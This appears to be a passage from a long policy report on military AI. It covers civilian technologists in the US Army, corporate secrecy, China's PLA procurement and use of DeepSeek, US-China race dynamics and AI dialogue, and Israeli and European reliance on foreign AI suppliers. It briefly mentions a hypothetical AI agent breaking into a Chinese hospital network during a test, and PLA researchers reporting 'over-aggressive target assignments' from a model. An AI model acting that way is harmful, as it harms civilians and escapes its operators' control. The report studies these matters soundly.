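Movement between companies and the armed forces is much better documented. The Army commissioned Knecht and two other technologists a year after the first four, and says it has cut the time this takes from more than 18 months to about six. It also wants lieutenants and captains with three to five years in the industry, and would place them in operational units, according to Task & Purpose's *The Army hopes to lure civilian tech workers*.

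The Army usually grants fewer than 50 direct commissions a year, mostly in fields such as medicine, law and the chaplaincy. A hospital does not become a military institution because one of its surgeons is a reservist. Commissions for senior executives raise a stronger concern than those for surgeons, who do not usually run companies that sell to the Army, or for young programmers, who have less influence over what their employers sell.

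### Secrecy and debate

Secrecy limited the argument at Google. Turner learned of the deal from a group chat at 11:45 p.m. and says the company never announced it internally. The researcher who spoke to Nolan said it felt as though Google had done the deal "in the dark".

Military classification explains only part of this. It can stop an engineer from learning whether an officer used Gemini to plan a strike, but it does not obviously stop a company from telling employees that it is negotiating a contract or describing the terms. OpenAI, for example, published the main clauses of its own classified agreement. Google had closed its internal forums long before it signed the deal, so the closure looks more like an employer avoiding trouble than the spread of a military habit.

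Secrecy about contracts and secrecy about military use reinforce each other. Staff who cannot see how the military uses a product can still argue about the contract's wording if they can read it. If they cannot read it either, they have to trust their managers, which Liguori said Google had encouraged them to do, according to International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026).

### Speed and restraint in the armed forces

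Critics also worry about how contact with AI companies affects soldiers. Hegseth's January strategy and his staff cuts show that Pentagon leaders prize speed, but these were a politician's decisions, and there is no public evidence that such contact caused them.

Executives could bring a preference for speed into the military. A career officer spends years in an institution that teaches the law of war and the duty to refuse unlawful orders, while the first members of Detachment 201 had two weeks of training. An army may be more restrained than a start-up in this respect, and "militarised" is a misleading word for a company that releases products before testing them.

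### The case for taking part

Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska wrote the best-known reply to the protesters, *The Technological Republic* (2025). They point out that Silicon Valley grew out of military and government research. They believe a later generation of engineers devoted its talent to advertising and consumer apps while relying on the protection of armed forces it declined to help, and that it owes the country something in return. They also argue that rivals will build AI weapons whatever Americans decide, so refusing would only ensure that less scrupulous governments have the best ones.

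Karp and Zamiska also separate the decision to fight from the duty to equip those who fight. A citizen can oppose a war and still want soldiers to have good rifles, and Karp and Zamiska think the same applies to software. The Pentagon objects to a supplier's veto because nobody elected the supplier, and that objection also applies to protesting engineers.

Palantir profits when people accept this argument, but that does not make it wrong. People outside the company make similar points. Katherine Kuzminski, a specialist in military personnel at a Washington think tank, told Military.com that a war in the Indo-Pacific would require more people like the members of Detachment 201. She would also recruit logistics experts from firms such as UPS and FedEx.

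The comparison with a rifle has limits. Rifle makers know what their product is for, whereas Liguori joined DeepMind to work on power grids. Software for planning strikes can also influence how much force a government uses, as the opening of the Iran war suggests, so the decision to fight and the choice of equipment are not fully separate. And a duty to help defend a democracy does not determine the terms of a contract. Turner accepts, for the sake of argument, that the United States will lose to authoritarian states unless it adopts autonomous weapons. Even then, Google could have offered the Pentagon some uses and refused others.

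Karp and Zamiska's own account of good engineering gives companies a reason to protect dissent. They praise people who resist the pressure to conform, and discuss Solomon Asch's experiments, in which volunteers agreed with a group that was obviously wrong about the length of a line. Engineers who resist that kind of pressure are also likely to contradict their managers about a contract.

A right to refuse projects, as demanded by the British union, would let a company do military work without forcing every engineer to take part. But its supporters should take seriously that if the people most worried about targeting software all opt out, the least worried will build it.

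### Does civilian caution reach the military?

The most attractive argument for closer contact between AI companies and armed forces is that careful engineers can make armed forces more careful. Google's withdrawal from Maven gives this argument some support, since the staff protest kept Google's engineers out of targeting but did not stop development of the software. Nobody can know whether Maven would have better safeguards today if the engineers had stayed.

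Anthropic stayed involved until the Pentagon excluded it for refusing to give up its last two limits. A supplier that must drop its limits whenever the customer objects can bring very little caution to the work, though Karp and Zamiska's supporters could say that Anthropic's stubbornness let less cautious suppliers take its place.

Hassabis has defended staying involved to keep some influence. Turner replies that this involvement produced no binding limits in the classified contract, though he concedes that it may have prevented something worse. Google's ethics review did lead it to leave the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest, which kept its staff from working on the drones but did not make the drones safer.

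Detachment 201 has had a chance to bring some civilian caution into the Army. Miller told DefenseScoop that its first members helped adapt technology from self-driving cars for robots in the air and at sea. Companies that make such cars know a lot about how software fails around pedestrians. The Army may have acquired their testing methods along with the technology, but it has published no details. Its list of the unit's achievements covers munitions supply chains, factories, autonomous systems and defences against drones, but does not mention testing or the protection of civilians.

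The best example of contact with developers making the military more careful is still the Scarlet Dragon exercises, where soldiers and developers worked together to fix an algorithm that was performing poorly. Everyone involved wanted the software to work. Civilian engineers have had much less success when caution meant telling the Pentagon it could not do something. The main exception is the surveillance limit that OpenAI added in March.

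## China's military AI and the claim of a race

Americans who want the Pentagon to adopt AI faster usually cite China as the reason. They argue that China is building military AI, that it is close to the United States or ahead of it, and that moving faster makes the United States safer. Procurement records support the first claim well. Whether the second is true depends on whether one compares AI models or armed forces, and the third does not follow from the first two.

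### What the Chinese military wants AI for

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, describes its modernisation in three stages. Mechanisation adds machines such as tanks, and informatisation connects them with networks and data. "Intelligentisation" uses AI and other new technology to analyse the data and act on it faster. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains that the PLA is now working on the second and third stages together.

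PLA doctrine also includes "system destruction warfare", which means striking the communications, sensors and command posts that let an enemy's ships and aircraft fight together, rather than wearing down the ships and aircraft one by one. AI is supposed to find those weak points quickly by combining data from many sensors, much as Maven does for the Pentagon.

The PLA is also motivated by doubts about its officers' judgment, a motive American officials seldom mention for their own forces. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA sees decision-support software as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. China last fought a major war in 1979, so few of its serving officers have seen combat. But officers have little reason to overrule the software if their superiors trust it more than they trust them.

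### What a tender proves

Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related tenders that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. These invitations to bid describe the work the PLA wants done. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to detect American ships and submarines, predict social unrest from news and social media, or produce deepfakes.

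A tender proves that someone in the PLA wanted a product, but not that a company delivered it, that it worked or that any unit used it. Most budgets were small and deadlines were often three to six months, which suggests that the projects were experiments. The researchers found no tender for a major weapons system, but they had no access to classified tenders, so the PLA's most advanced projects may be missing. Outsiders cannot easily check the findings because the tenders are no longer online and the researchers withheld references to individual documents.

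The totals depend heavily on what counts as AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), by the commercial data firm Datenna, found only 1,617 tenders since 2020 by searching for Chinese words for "smart" and "intelligence". Probasco and colleagues found more than five times as many in two years, partly because they included virtual-reality equipment, data systems and smart manufacturing.

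Contract awards are stronger evidence than tenders. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a study for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, found dozens of PLA procurement documents over six months calling for tools based on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Private companies won most of the contracts. One of them, Shanxi 100 Trust, builds its computers mainly around Huawei chips and appears to have defence contracts worth tens of millions of renminbi, or a few million dollars. By comparison, Palantir's Maven contract has a ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion, though the PLA may spend far more in secret.

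State-owned firms are still the PLA's leading AI suppliers overall, according to CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*. But the PLA, like the Pentagon, turns to commercial companies for the newest models.

### DeepSeek in planning, vehicles and drones

Anyone can download and modify DeepSeek's models, so a military can run one on its own network without asking the company. The Pentagon had to fight Anthropic over usage limits when it sought similar freedom. FDD's *China’s Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025) cites a South China Morning Post report that the PLA had begun using DeepSeek for non-combat duties and was studying whether it could help in combat. Reuters later found a dozen tenders naming DeepSeek and one naming Alibaba's Qwen, according to BusinessWorld.

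The PLA probably uses American models too. Recorded Future, a cybersecurity company, judged it very likely in *Artificial Eyes* that the PLA and China's defence industry had adapted foreign models, including models from Meta and OpenAI, for intelligence work. An American company that publishes a better open model may therefore also be supplying the PLA.

In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a vehicle that runs on DeepSeek and can perform combat-support tasks autonomously at 50 kilometres an hour, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*. A large language model is a poor choice for steering at that speed, so DeepSeek may interpret orders or plan routes while other software drives. Norinco did not respond to Reuters' questions. The PLA also issued a tender for robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives, but Reuters could not confirm that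 anyone had supplied them (DroneXL, 2025).

The Week (2025) repeats the claim that a planning system using DeepSeek could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, or about five thousandths of a second each. Unless a huge number of copies ran in parallel, the model could not have written even a sentence about each scenario, so it probably set up or summarised a simpler simulation. The figure is evidence of fast computing, but it does not show whether the plans were any good.

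Chinese military researchers have their own doubts about DeepSeek. Some cited by Cheung and Lau praise it for needing less computing power, but experts at the PLA's artillery and air-defence academy found one of its models, R1, too large for small autonomous vehicles and drones. They preferred V3, but warned that it sometimes produced "over-aggressive target assignments". They describe V3 as more compact, which is puzzling because DeepSeek built R1 on V3 and the full versions are the same size. Other researchers complained of tests with small samples and of results that they could not reproduce on a poor network. Chinese researchers have little to gain by criticising a national champion, so these complaints are more informative than Norinco's publicity.

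### China's reasons and America's

China presents its military AI as defensive. Its 2019 white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, accused the United States of intensifying competition among major powers. It warned of technological surprise and a growing technology gap, and said the PLA still lagged far behind the world's leading militaries.

China thus cited being behind as a reason to hurry, while Hegseth cited being ahead. Their other arguments are more alike. Both militaries promise faster decisions and more precise strikes. Beijing wants "algorithmic sovereignty", meaning less dependence on Western technology, while a Pentagon official praised GenAI.mil for being built on American technology. China has the stronger argument for self-reliance, since Washington cut off its supply of advanced Nvidia chips in 2022.

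### Is China close?

Most people who compare American and Chinese models say the American ones are still better. Probasco and colleagues say that China trails in developing frontier models. The Pentagon told Congress in December 2025 that Chinese developers had narrowed the gap during 2024 (DefenseScoop, 2025). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that the United States was "obviously" ahead (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

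However, Probasco and colleagues warn that the PLA could still deploy AI better than the US military does, even with weaker models. A mediocre model that officers use every day may be worth more to them than an excellent one still awaiting security approval. The public evidence on deployment also favours the United States. Maven has more than 100,000 users and US forces have relied on it in a war. No one has published evidence of a Chinese system in use on that scale, though China could be keeping one secret.

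An overall ranking may also be the wrong measure. Many PLA tenders concern finding ships and submarines. China could be well behind in AI generally and still build software good enough to threaten an aircraft carrier near Taiwan.

Even if the gap is small, faster adoption by the Pentagon is only one way to widen it. CSET researchers argue for restricting China's access to chips instead. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* points out that many of the models the PLA requests, including DeepSeek's, were trained on American-designed chips. The Trump administration has restricted the best chips but licenses sales of Nvidia's less advanced H200. Such sales may keep Chinese buyers dependent on American technology, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that every month of lead is vital.

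### When does moving faster help?

Political scientists call it a "security dilemma" when one state arms to protect itself, a rival sees the weapons as a threat and arms in response, and both end up less safe. A simple game shows when rushing makes sense. The United States and China each choose whether to test military AI fully or rush it into service. In the table, the first number is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

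| | China tests | China rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States tests | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States rushes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China tests, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by rushing and 3 by testing. If China rushes, the United States gets 2 by rushing and 1 by testing. Rushing is better for the United States in both cases, and the same is true for China, so both rush and get 2, although each would get 3 if both tested. An American official who argues for speed in this game is right about what the United States should do on its own. But an agreement to test would be better for both countries if each could verify that the other was keeping it.

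If being the only one to rush is worth 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because a rival can copy new software within months, the United States still does better to rush when China rushes, but it does better to test when China tests. Its choice therefore depends on how likely China is to test. If *p* is that probability, the expected payoff is 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) from testing and 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from rushing, so testing is better when *p* is more than two-thirds. If the true probability is 80 per cent but American analysts put it at 50 per cent, the United States will rush by mistake, and China may then rush in response.

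Failures can make rushing a mistake even if the two countries don't trust each other. If a country's result in the table is reduced by 1.5 whenever it rushes, to account for faulty software that hits its own troops or mistakes an exercise for an attack, testing becomes better whatever China does. When China tests, the United States gets 2.5 by rushing and 3 by testing. When China rushes, the United States gets 0.5 by rushing and 1 by testing. Testing is better whenever the reduction is more than 1, because that is how much a country gains by rushing in the original table.

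This works only if the country that rushes suffers the harm or cares about whoever does. The mistake at Minab killed Iranian children and teachers. A government that gives little weight to deaths abroad may still think rushing is worthwhile.

The game also allows only one decision, but governments choose repeatedly and can rush some systems, such as office software, while testing others.

### The missile gap

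American officials have overestimated a rival's weapons before. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. The next year, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged American fears by boasting about his missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. In September 1961, after American satellites had photographed Soviet territory, the intelligence agencies cut their estimate of the current force to between 10 and 25 launchers, when the real number was probably about four.

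President Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed, partly because of photographs from U-2 spy planes that he could not publish. He still sped up American missile programmes under pressure from Congress and the press. Kennedy expanded them further, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

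But the overestimate cannot explain the whole build-up. McNamara had told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, and the administration kept expanding the force after the September estimate. The Air Force wanted even more missiles. Fear of a Soviet lead helped start the purchases, but other interests kept them going after that fear proved unfounded.

The Soviet Union built up its own force and had more intercontinental missiles than the United States by about 1970. This buildup fits the security dilemma, but it also supports the concern about underestimating a rival. Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, found in 1974 that the Pentagon's 1960s forecasts of Soviet missile numbers had usually been too low.

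Satellites could settle the missile gap dispute because launch sites are large and stay in one place. They cannot detect which model the PLA runs on a classified network or how long anyone tested it. An overestimate or underestimate of China's military AI could therefore last longer than the mistaken belief in a missile gap did.

### The argument about race rhetoric

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even if no race exists, because it encourages governments to neglect safety, makes cooperation harder and may start the race it describes. They thought winning would also be risky, because one group could gain too much power.

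In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that China's leaders were racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He warned that Americans who claimed otherwise could bring about the race they feared. The PLA's tenders do not refute this argument, since a navy can want help finding submarines without its government trying to build superintelligence. However, the argument does not rule out military competition.

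People who think the competition is real can point out that the PLA published the tenders in CSET's study before Hegseth wrote his memorandum, so the memorandum's race language cannot have caused them. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes the two countries as "locked in a contest" that will shape the balance of power for decades. It argues that China's open models and its manufacturing strengthen each other, because cheap models make it easier to put AI into factories and robots. If that is right, gentler language from Washington would do little to slow China.

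American actions may have influenced China more than American speeches did. DroneXL reports that China's push for domestic technology intensified after the 2022 chip ban. The ban was meant to slow the PLA, but it also gave the PLA a reason to develop a supply that Washington could not cut off. It may still have been worthwhile if, on balance, it slowed China's progress.

Survey experiments suggest that talk of an arms race can affect public opinion. Michael Horowitz found in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016) that Americans were more supportive of developing autonomous weapons when they feared that other countries or armed groups were doing so.

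*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, describes a 2018 experiment that tested competing arguments about a US-China arms race on American adults. Some participants read that the United States should stay ahead, and others read that a race could lead to a catastrophic war. Participants who were warned of the risks supported cooperation with China more than they supported extra investment in military AI. On average, though, the public weakly favoured both, and many people did not see them as alternatives.

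Zhang and Dafoe told every participant, including the control group, that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Their experiment can therefore compare the effects of different arguments about a race, but it can't measure the effect of hearing about one at all. Public opinion may also matter little to decisions made inside the Pentagon.

### A dialogue without brakes

In September 2026 China's commerce ministry announced that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI within their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). (They had held separate talks on AI in Geneva in 2024.) At a summit in Washington the same month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments' official texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes,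 are almost the same, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On September 30, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones.

These positions are compatible. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and kept building missiles. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network during a test, a quick message could keep the Chinese government from treating the break-in as an attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to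 share.

The channel would not make rushing less attractive, but another part of the dialogue might. On November 10 Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A government that knows its rival tests carefully has less reason to skip its own tests, though exchanging practices would not prove that either side follows them.

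Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after the Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent announced the next day that the presidents had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He said the agreement had nothing to do with competition, in which the United States "must stay ahead". Frudd writes that Trump told reporters the same day that "whoever wins SI wins".

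Bessent's account leaves the scope of the agreement unclear. He said humans should be involved in "any" military decision AI makes, but he also referred only to "major" actions. Neither version would require much change to targeting as the Pentagon describes it, in which people already approve the targets. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers far more decisions, but it did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

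Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's advice. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that as of November 28 neither government had explained how the pledge would work. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the pledge in writing.

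## Israel and Europe: militaries that depend on foreign AI suppliers

The American and Chinese armed forces can buy leading AI models from companies in their own countries. Most other militaries have to get some of their AI from abroad, and a foreign company can then limit what they do with it. Microsoft did this in September 2025, when it cut off some services to Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency. European governments buying military AI at about the same time differed in how much control they tried to keep.

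### What Israel rented and what it built

After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, the war strained the Israeli military's own servers, and the military turned to outside suppliers. *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press investigation that reviewed internal company data, found that by March 2024 the military was using Microsoft's and OpenAI's AI nearly 200 times as much as before the attack.

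That number doesn't show how much AI the military was using, because the starting level is not public. The data the military stored with Microsoft only doubled, to more than 13.6 petabytes in July 2024, and its use of Microsoft's servers rose by almost two-thirds in the first two months of the war. AI use probably grew so much faster because it started from a very low level.

Israel's military bought OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. An investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine, reposted by Progressive Hub, names GPT-4 as one of them. OpenAI told the AP that it had no partnership with Israel's military, which can be true even if Israeli analysts used its models every day. OpenAI's usage policy prohibited customers from harming people, but Microsoft was the company that dealt with the military.

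An Israeli intelligence officer told the AP that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls, texts and audio messages. Analysts then searched the text, for example for a conversation between two people in a 50-page document. The officer said Azure could also find passages in which one person gave another directions, which the military's own AI systems could use to work out a location.

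Those systems were Israeli. According to intelligence officers' statements to reporters, summarised in The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026), Lavender scored people from 0 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and The Gospel suggested buildings to strike. One officer said staff often spent about 20 seconds on a person Lavender had flagged, mainly to check that the target was male. The Israeli military denies having had an automated kill list and says these tools assist analysts who make their own decisions.

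The AP's evidence shows that American services prepared material that Israeli officers and software used to choose targets, so an error in that material could affect who is targeted. The evidence does not show that an American model chose a target itself. If a translation turned "I'll bring the boxes" into "I'll bring the rockets", the speaker might become a suspect, and an analyst would have to go back to the recording to find the mistake. The military says an Arabic speaker is supposed to check translations. One officer told the AP he had seen targeting mistakes that came from faulty machine translation, though the AP did not establish whose software was at fault.

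The military told the AP that its AI tools produced more targets faster without losing accuracy, and had often reduced civilian casualties. It did not answer detailed questions about the commercial models, so outsiders cannot check these claims.

### Why Microsoft acted

Microsoft first responded to the reports about Gaza in May 2025, saying that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people there (Microsoft, 2025). In the same statement, it admitted that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli defence ministry did on other companies' clouds. The reviews therefore could not rule out that its technology had been used to harm people.

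On August 6, +972 Magazine, the Guardian and the Hebrew outlet Local Call published a more specific allegation. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reports that Unit 8200, which had once stored the calls of tens of thousands of suspects on its own servers, could keep the calls of millions of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank in a separate area of Azure. Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan lethal air strikes in Gaza. Several others said the archive had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks.

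According to leaked documents, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, though the documents did not show how much belonged to Unit 8200. Microsoft said it had not known about any surveillance of civilians. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had ever helped it store or process data.

Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. Investigators reviewed Microsoft's invoices, emails and other business records, but not the content the ministry had stored. On September 25, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the company had found evidence for parts of the story, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. This evidence is hard to reconcile with the Israeli military's denial. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith also thanked the Guardian because its sources had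 information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments to customers.

The published allegations clearly triggered the change in Microsoft's public position. Employees had been protesting for more than a year, and 60 investors had asked in July for a review of how the company monitors customers who misuse its AI, but the position changed only after the August report. Pressure from staff and investors probably made the report harder to ignore, as did the location of the data. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* says Microsoft was believed to fear legal and regulatory trouble in Europe, where the servers were.

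Israel's Justice Ministry had warned of that risk in 2022, but Unit 8200 went ahead. According to +972 Magazine, the ministry said that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel, and that the Netherlands was preparing a similar law.

### What stopped and what continued

Microsoft ended one unit's access for one purpose by disabling specified subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, but it continued to do business with the Israeli military. Smith said the company's cybersecurity work for Israel would continue, and the ministry kept its Windows and Office licences. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says the company still provides the ministry with Azure AI services, including translation, so other units can still use the same kind of tool.

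Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025) called Microsoft's decision to block the Israeli military from some services "an important first step". That seems right, but Microsoft acted about seven weeks after the August report was published. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the surveillance archive, as much as 8,000 terabytes, out of the Netherlands within days of the report, according to a Guardian story in the Irish Examiner, *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. Military officials quoted in The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data* said the unit had backed everything up and lost nothing.

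Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to put the data on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the newspaper's questions, so the destination is unconfirmed. Globes reported in May 2026 that defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, which makes the sources' account more plausible.

The head of Microsoft's Israeli office left in May 2026 after an investigation into whether the office had been open with headquarters about the ministry's work, according to Globes. *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reported that the company announced on June 4 that it had finished the inquiry. Microsoft promised stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts and a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. The reviews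 may do more than the cut-off did, because a company has the most influence before a military moves its data onto the company's systems.

Microsoft's business with the ministry is shrinking but has not stopped. Globes expected the ministry to renew its contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026. Madhyamam's *Microsoft signed $125m contract with Israel during first year of Gaza genocide*, relaying Middle East Eye, describes a software licence deal that runs to 2027, so there may be more than one contract.

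### A contract written to prevent a cut-off

Israel had already tried to protect itself from this kind of decision. In 2021 it awarded Google and Amazon a $1.2 billion cloud contract called Nimbus, and the companies agreed to build data centres in Israel. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink* says leaked Finance Ministry documents show that the companies are not allowed to restrict how Israel uses their products, even if it breaks their terms of service. Microsoft also bid, and lost partly because it refused some of Israel's terms, according to Engadget's *Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts*.

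If a foreign court makes Google or Amazon hand over Israeli data and forbids the company to say so, the contract also reportedly requires the company to send Israel a payment that identifies the country by its dialling code. A payment of 3,900 shekels would mean Italy, whose code is +39.

The Nimbus clause resembles the "any lawful use" terms that the Pentagon demanded, but Israel got it five years earlier and from foreign companies. Israel had a large contract to offer and several bidders, as the Pentagon did when it found other suppliers to replace Anthropic.

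The Israel Democracy Institute's *Microsoft's Kill Switch Over Israel's National Security* argues that Nimbus does not solve the problem. It says that Google's and Amazon's acceptable-use rules still apply, but the leaked documents conflict with this claim. Its stronger argument is that the companies run even the servers located in Israel. A contract can make it illegal or expensive for Google to switch off a service, but Google would still be able to do it, and the United States government could order it to do so whatever the contract says.

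The article also warns that brigades could lose the ability to coordinate in battle if a company disabled the software behind their maps and command systems. Unit 8200 had weeks of warning and somewhere else to move its archive. A unit in combat would have neither warning nor an alternative, so a cutoff is more dangerous for command systems than for an archive.

### Three European purchases

NATO bought a version of Maven from Palantir on March 25, 2025, for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. When NATO announced the purchase in April, it emphasised that the process had taken only six months from stating the requirement, but it did not publish the price. Earlier in March, the United States had briefly stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine, which was a clear warning about relying on American support. The purchase was nearly complete by then, and NATO,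 which already depends on American forces, went ahead.

In its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, Britain promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027. The government plans to spend more than £1 billion to connect sensors, weapons and commanders, so that a ship could detect a threat and a drone or aircraft could attack it. In September the Ministry of Defence announced a partnership with Palantir to develop AI for planning and targeting. Palantir said it would invest up to £1.5 billion in Britain, and the two sides would look for military work worth up to £750 million over five years. In December the ministry awarded Palantir a contract worth about £240 million without a competition.

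France chose a domestic supplier. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a Paris company that builds large language models. The agreement gives the forces and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models, which run on French infrastructure. A framework agreement sets the terms for later orders, so it does not show how much the forces will use the models.

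Only France gave sovereignty as its main reason. NATO stressed speed and the benefit of a common system for its members, while Britain stressed faster targeting, investment and jobs. Palantir's promised investment may be good for Britain, but the company is still subject to American law even if it opens offices in London.

### Four kinds of control

"Sovereign AI" can mean control of the model, the data, the computing hardware or the software that ties them together, and a military can have one without the others. Whoever controls the model decides what it refuses and whether it gets updates. Control of the data determines who can read it and which courts can demand it. The owner of the hardware can turn it off. The software, such as Maven, connects the other three to the people who use them.

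| | Model | Data | Hardware | Integrating software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Israel on Azure | American | Mostly in the Netherlands | Microsoft's | Israel's own targeting systems |
| Israel under Nimbus | American | In Israel | Google's and Amazon's | Israel's own targeting systems |
| NATO's Maven | Not public | NATO's | Not public | Palantir's |
| Britain and Palantir | Not public | The ministry says it keeps ownership | Not public | Palantir's |
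| France and Mistral | French | On French infrastructure | In France, with American-designed chips | Mostly separate from the agreement |

Israel and Britain have nearly opposite arrangements. Israel built the software that proposes targets and rented storage and language tools. Britain is relying on Palantir for much of the software its planners will use, but keeps ownership of its data. Owning data is less useful if the maps, the staff's habits and the links between records all depend on one company's product.

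France controls more of its military AI than either, but the model may be the easiest part to replace. The Pentagon moved Maven from Claude to other models within months, but a former official warned that the Pentagon could be tied to Palantir for a decade. A government that only needs a model nobody can withdraw can download an open one, as the Chinese military has done with DeepSeek. The agreement still lets France ask Mistral's engineers to adapt a model to secret French data without giving a foreign company access.

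French independence has limits too. The ministry bought its supercomputer for secret AI work from Orange, a French company, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, an American one. France's domestic intelligence agency has used Palantir's software since 2016. The Mistral agreement still gives France some independence, because chips already in a French building would keep working if Washington banned further sales, whereas a foreign cloud service can be cut off the same day. A ban would limit how fast France could expand its computing capacity, but France would have time to look for alternatives.

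Suppliers have noticed the demand, and Microsoft announced in February 2026 that customers could run large models on systems with no outside connection (Phillips, 2026, *Microsoft Sovereign Cloud adds governance, productivity and support for large AI models*). This removes much of the risk that a government could be cut off remotely. It also makes it much harder for Microsoft to disable services over how they are used, as it did for Unit 8200, because the company has said that it generally cannot see how customers use software on their own machines.

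### Did the American dispute strengthen the case?

All three European purchases came before the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026, so the dispute cannot have caused any of them. Microsoft's action against Unit 8200 came before the French agreement, but France had wanted technological independence for decades and would probably have preferred Mistral anyway.

The dispute gave Europeans a new reason to worry. The obvious risks had been that a supplier would object to a customer's conduct or that Washington would punish an ally. In February 2026, Washington instead acted against one of its own suppliers, and Palantir had to change the model inside its Pentagon software. An ally using the same product with the same model could have had that model suddenly replaced because of a dispute it had no part in. Whether NATO's version of Maven used Claude is not public.

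Anthropic's refusal showed that a domestic supplier is not always reliable, and Mistral could refuse the French forces something too. But a government has legal power over a domestic supplier. Hegseth could threaten to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude, while Israel had no comparable law to use against a company in Washington state and could only switch suppliers.

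Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance would also have done little to protect people outside the United States, because it covered only Americans. Smith said Microsoft's rule against mass surveillance of civilians applied in every country. A European government worried about American spying has more reason to welcome Microsoft's rule than Anthropic's, even though Microsoft's rule could also restrict that government's own agencies.

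### How well can a company act as a brake?

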